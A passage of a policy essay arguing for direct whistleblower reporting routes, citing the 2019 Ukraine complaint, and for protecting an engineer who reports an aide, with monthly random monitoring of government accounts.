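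A whistleblower should be able to go directly to the inspector general, the congressional monitor or both parties' leaders, even with classified evidence. The existing law for intelligence employees shows why the route must be direct. In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, who was supposed to pass it to Congress, withheld it for weeks. Congress learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump fired the inspector general the following April.

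An engineer who reported an aide would need to keep her pay and security clearance until someone outside the corporation had judged the report. Managers could still move her to dull work, and the President could argue that he alone decides who sees secrets. The clause would be useless if nobody reported the aide, so the monitor should also examine a random sample of government accounts each month.
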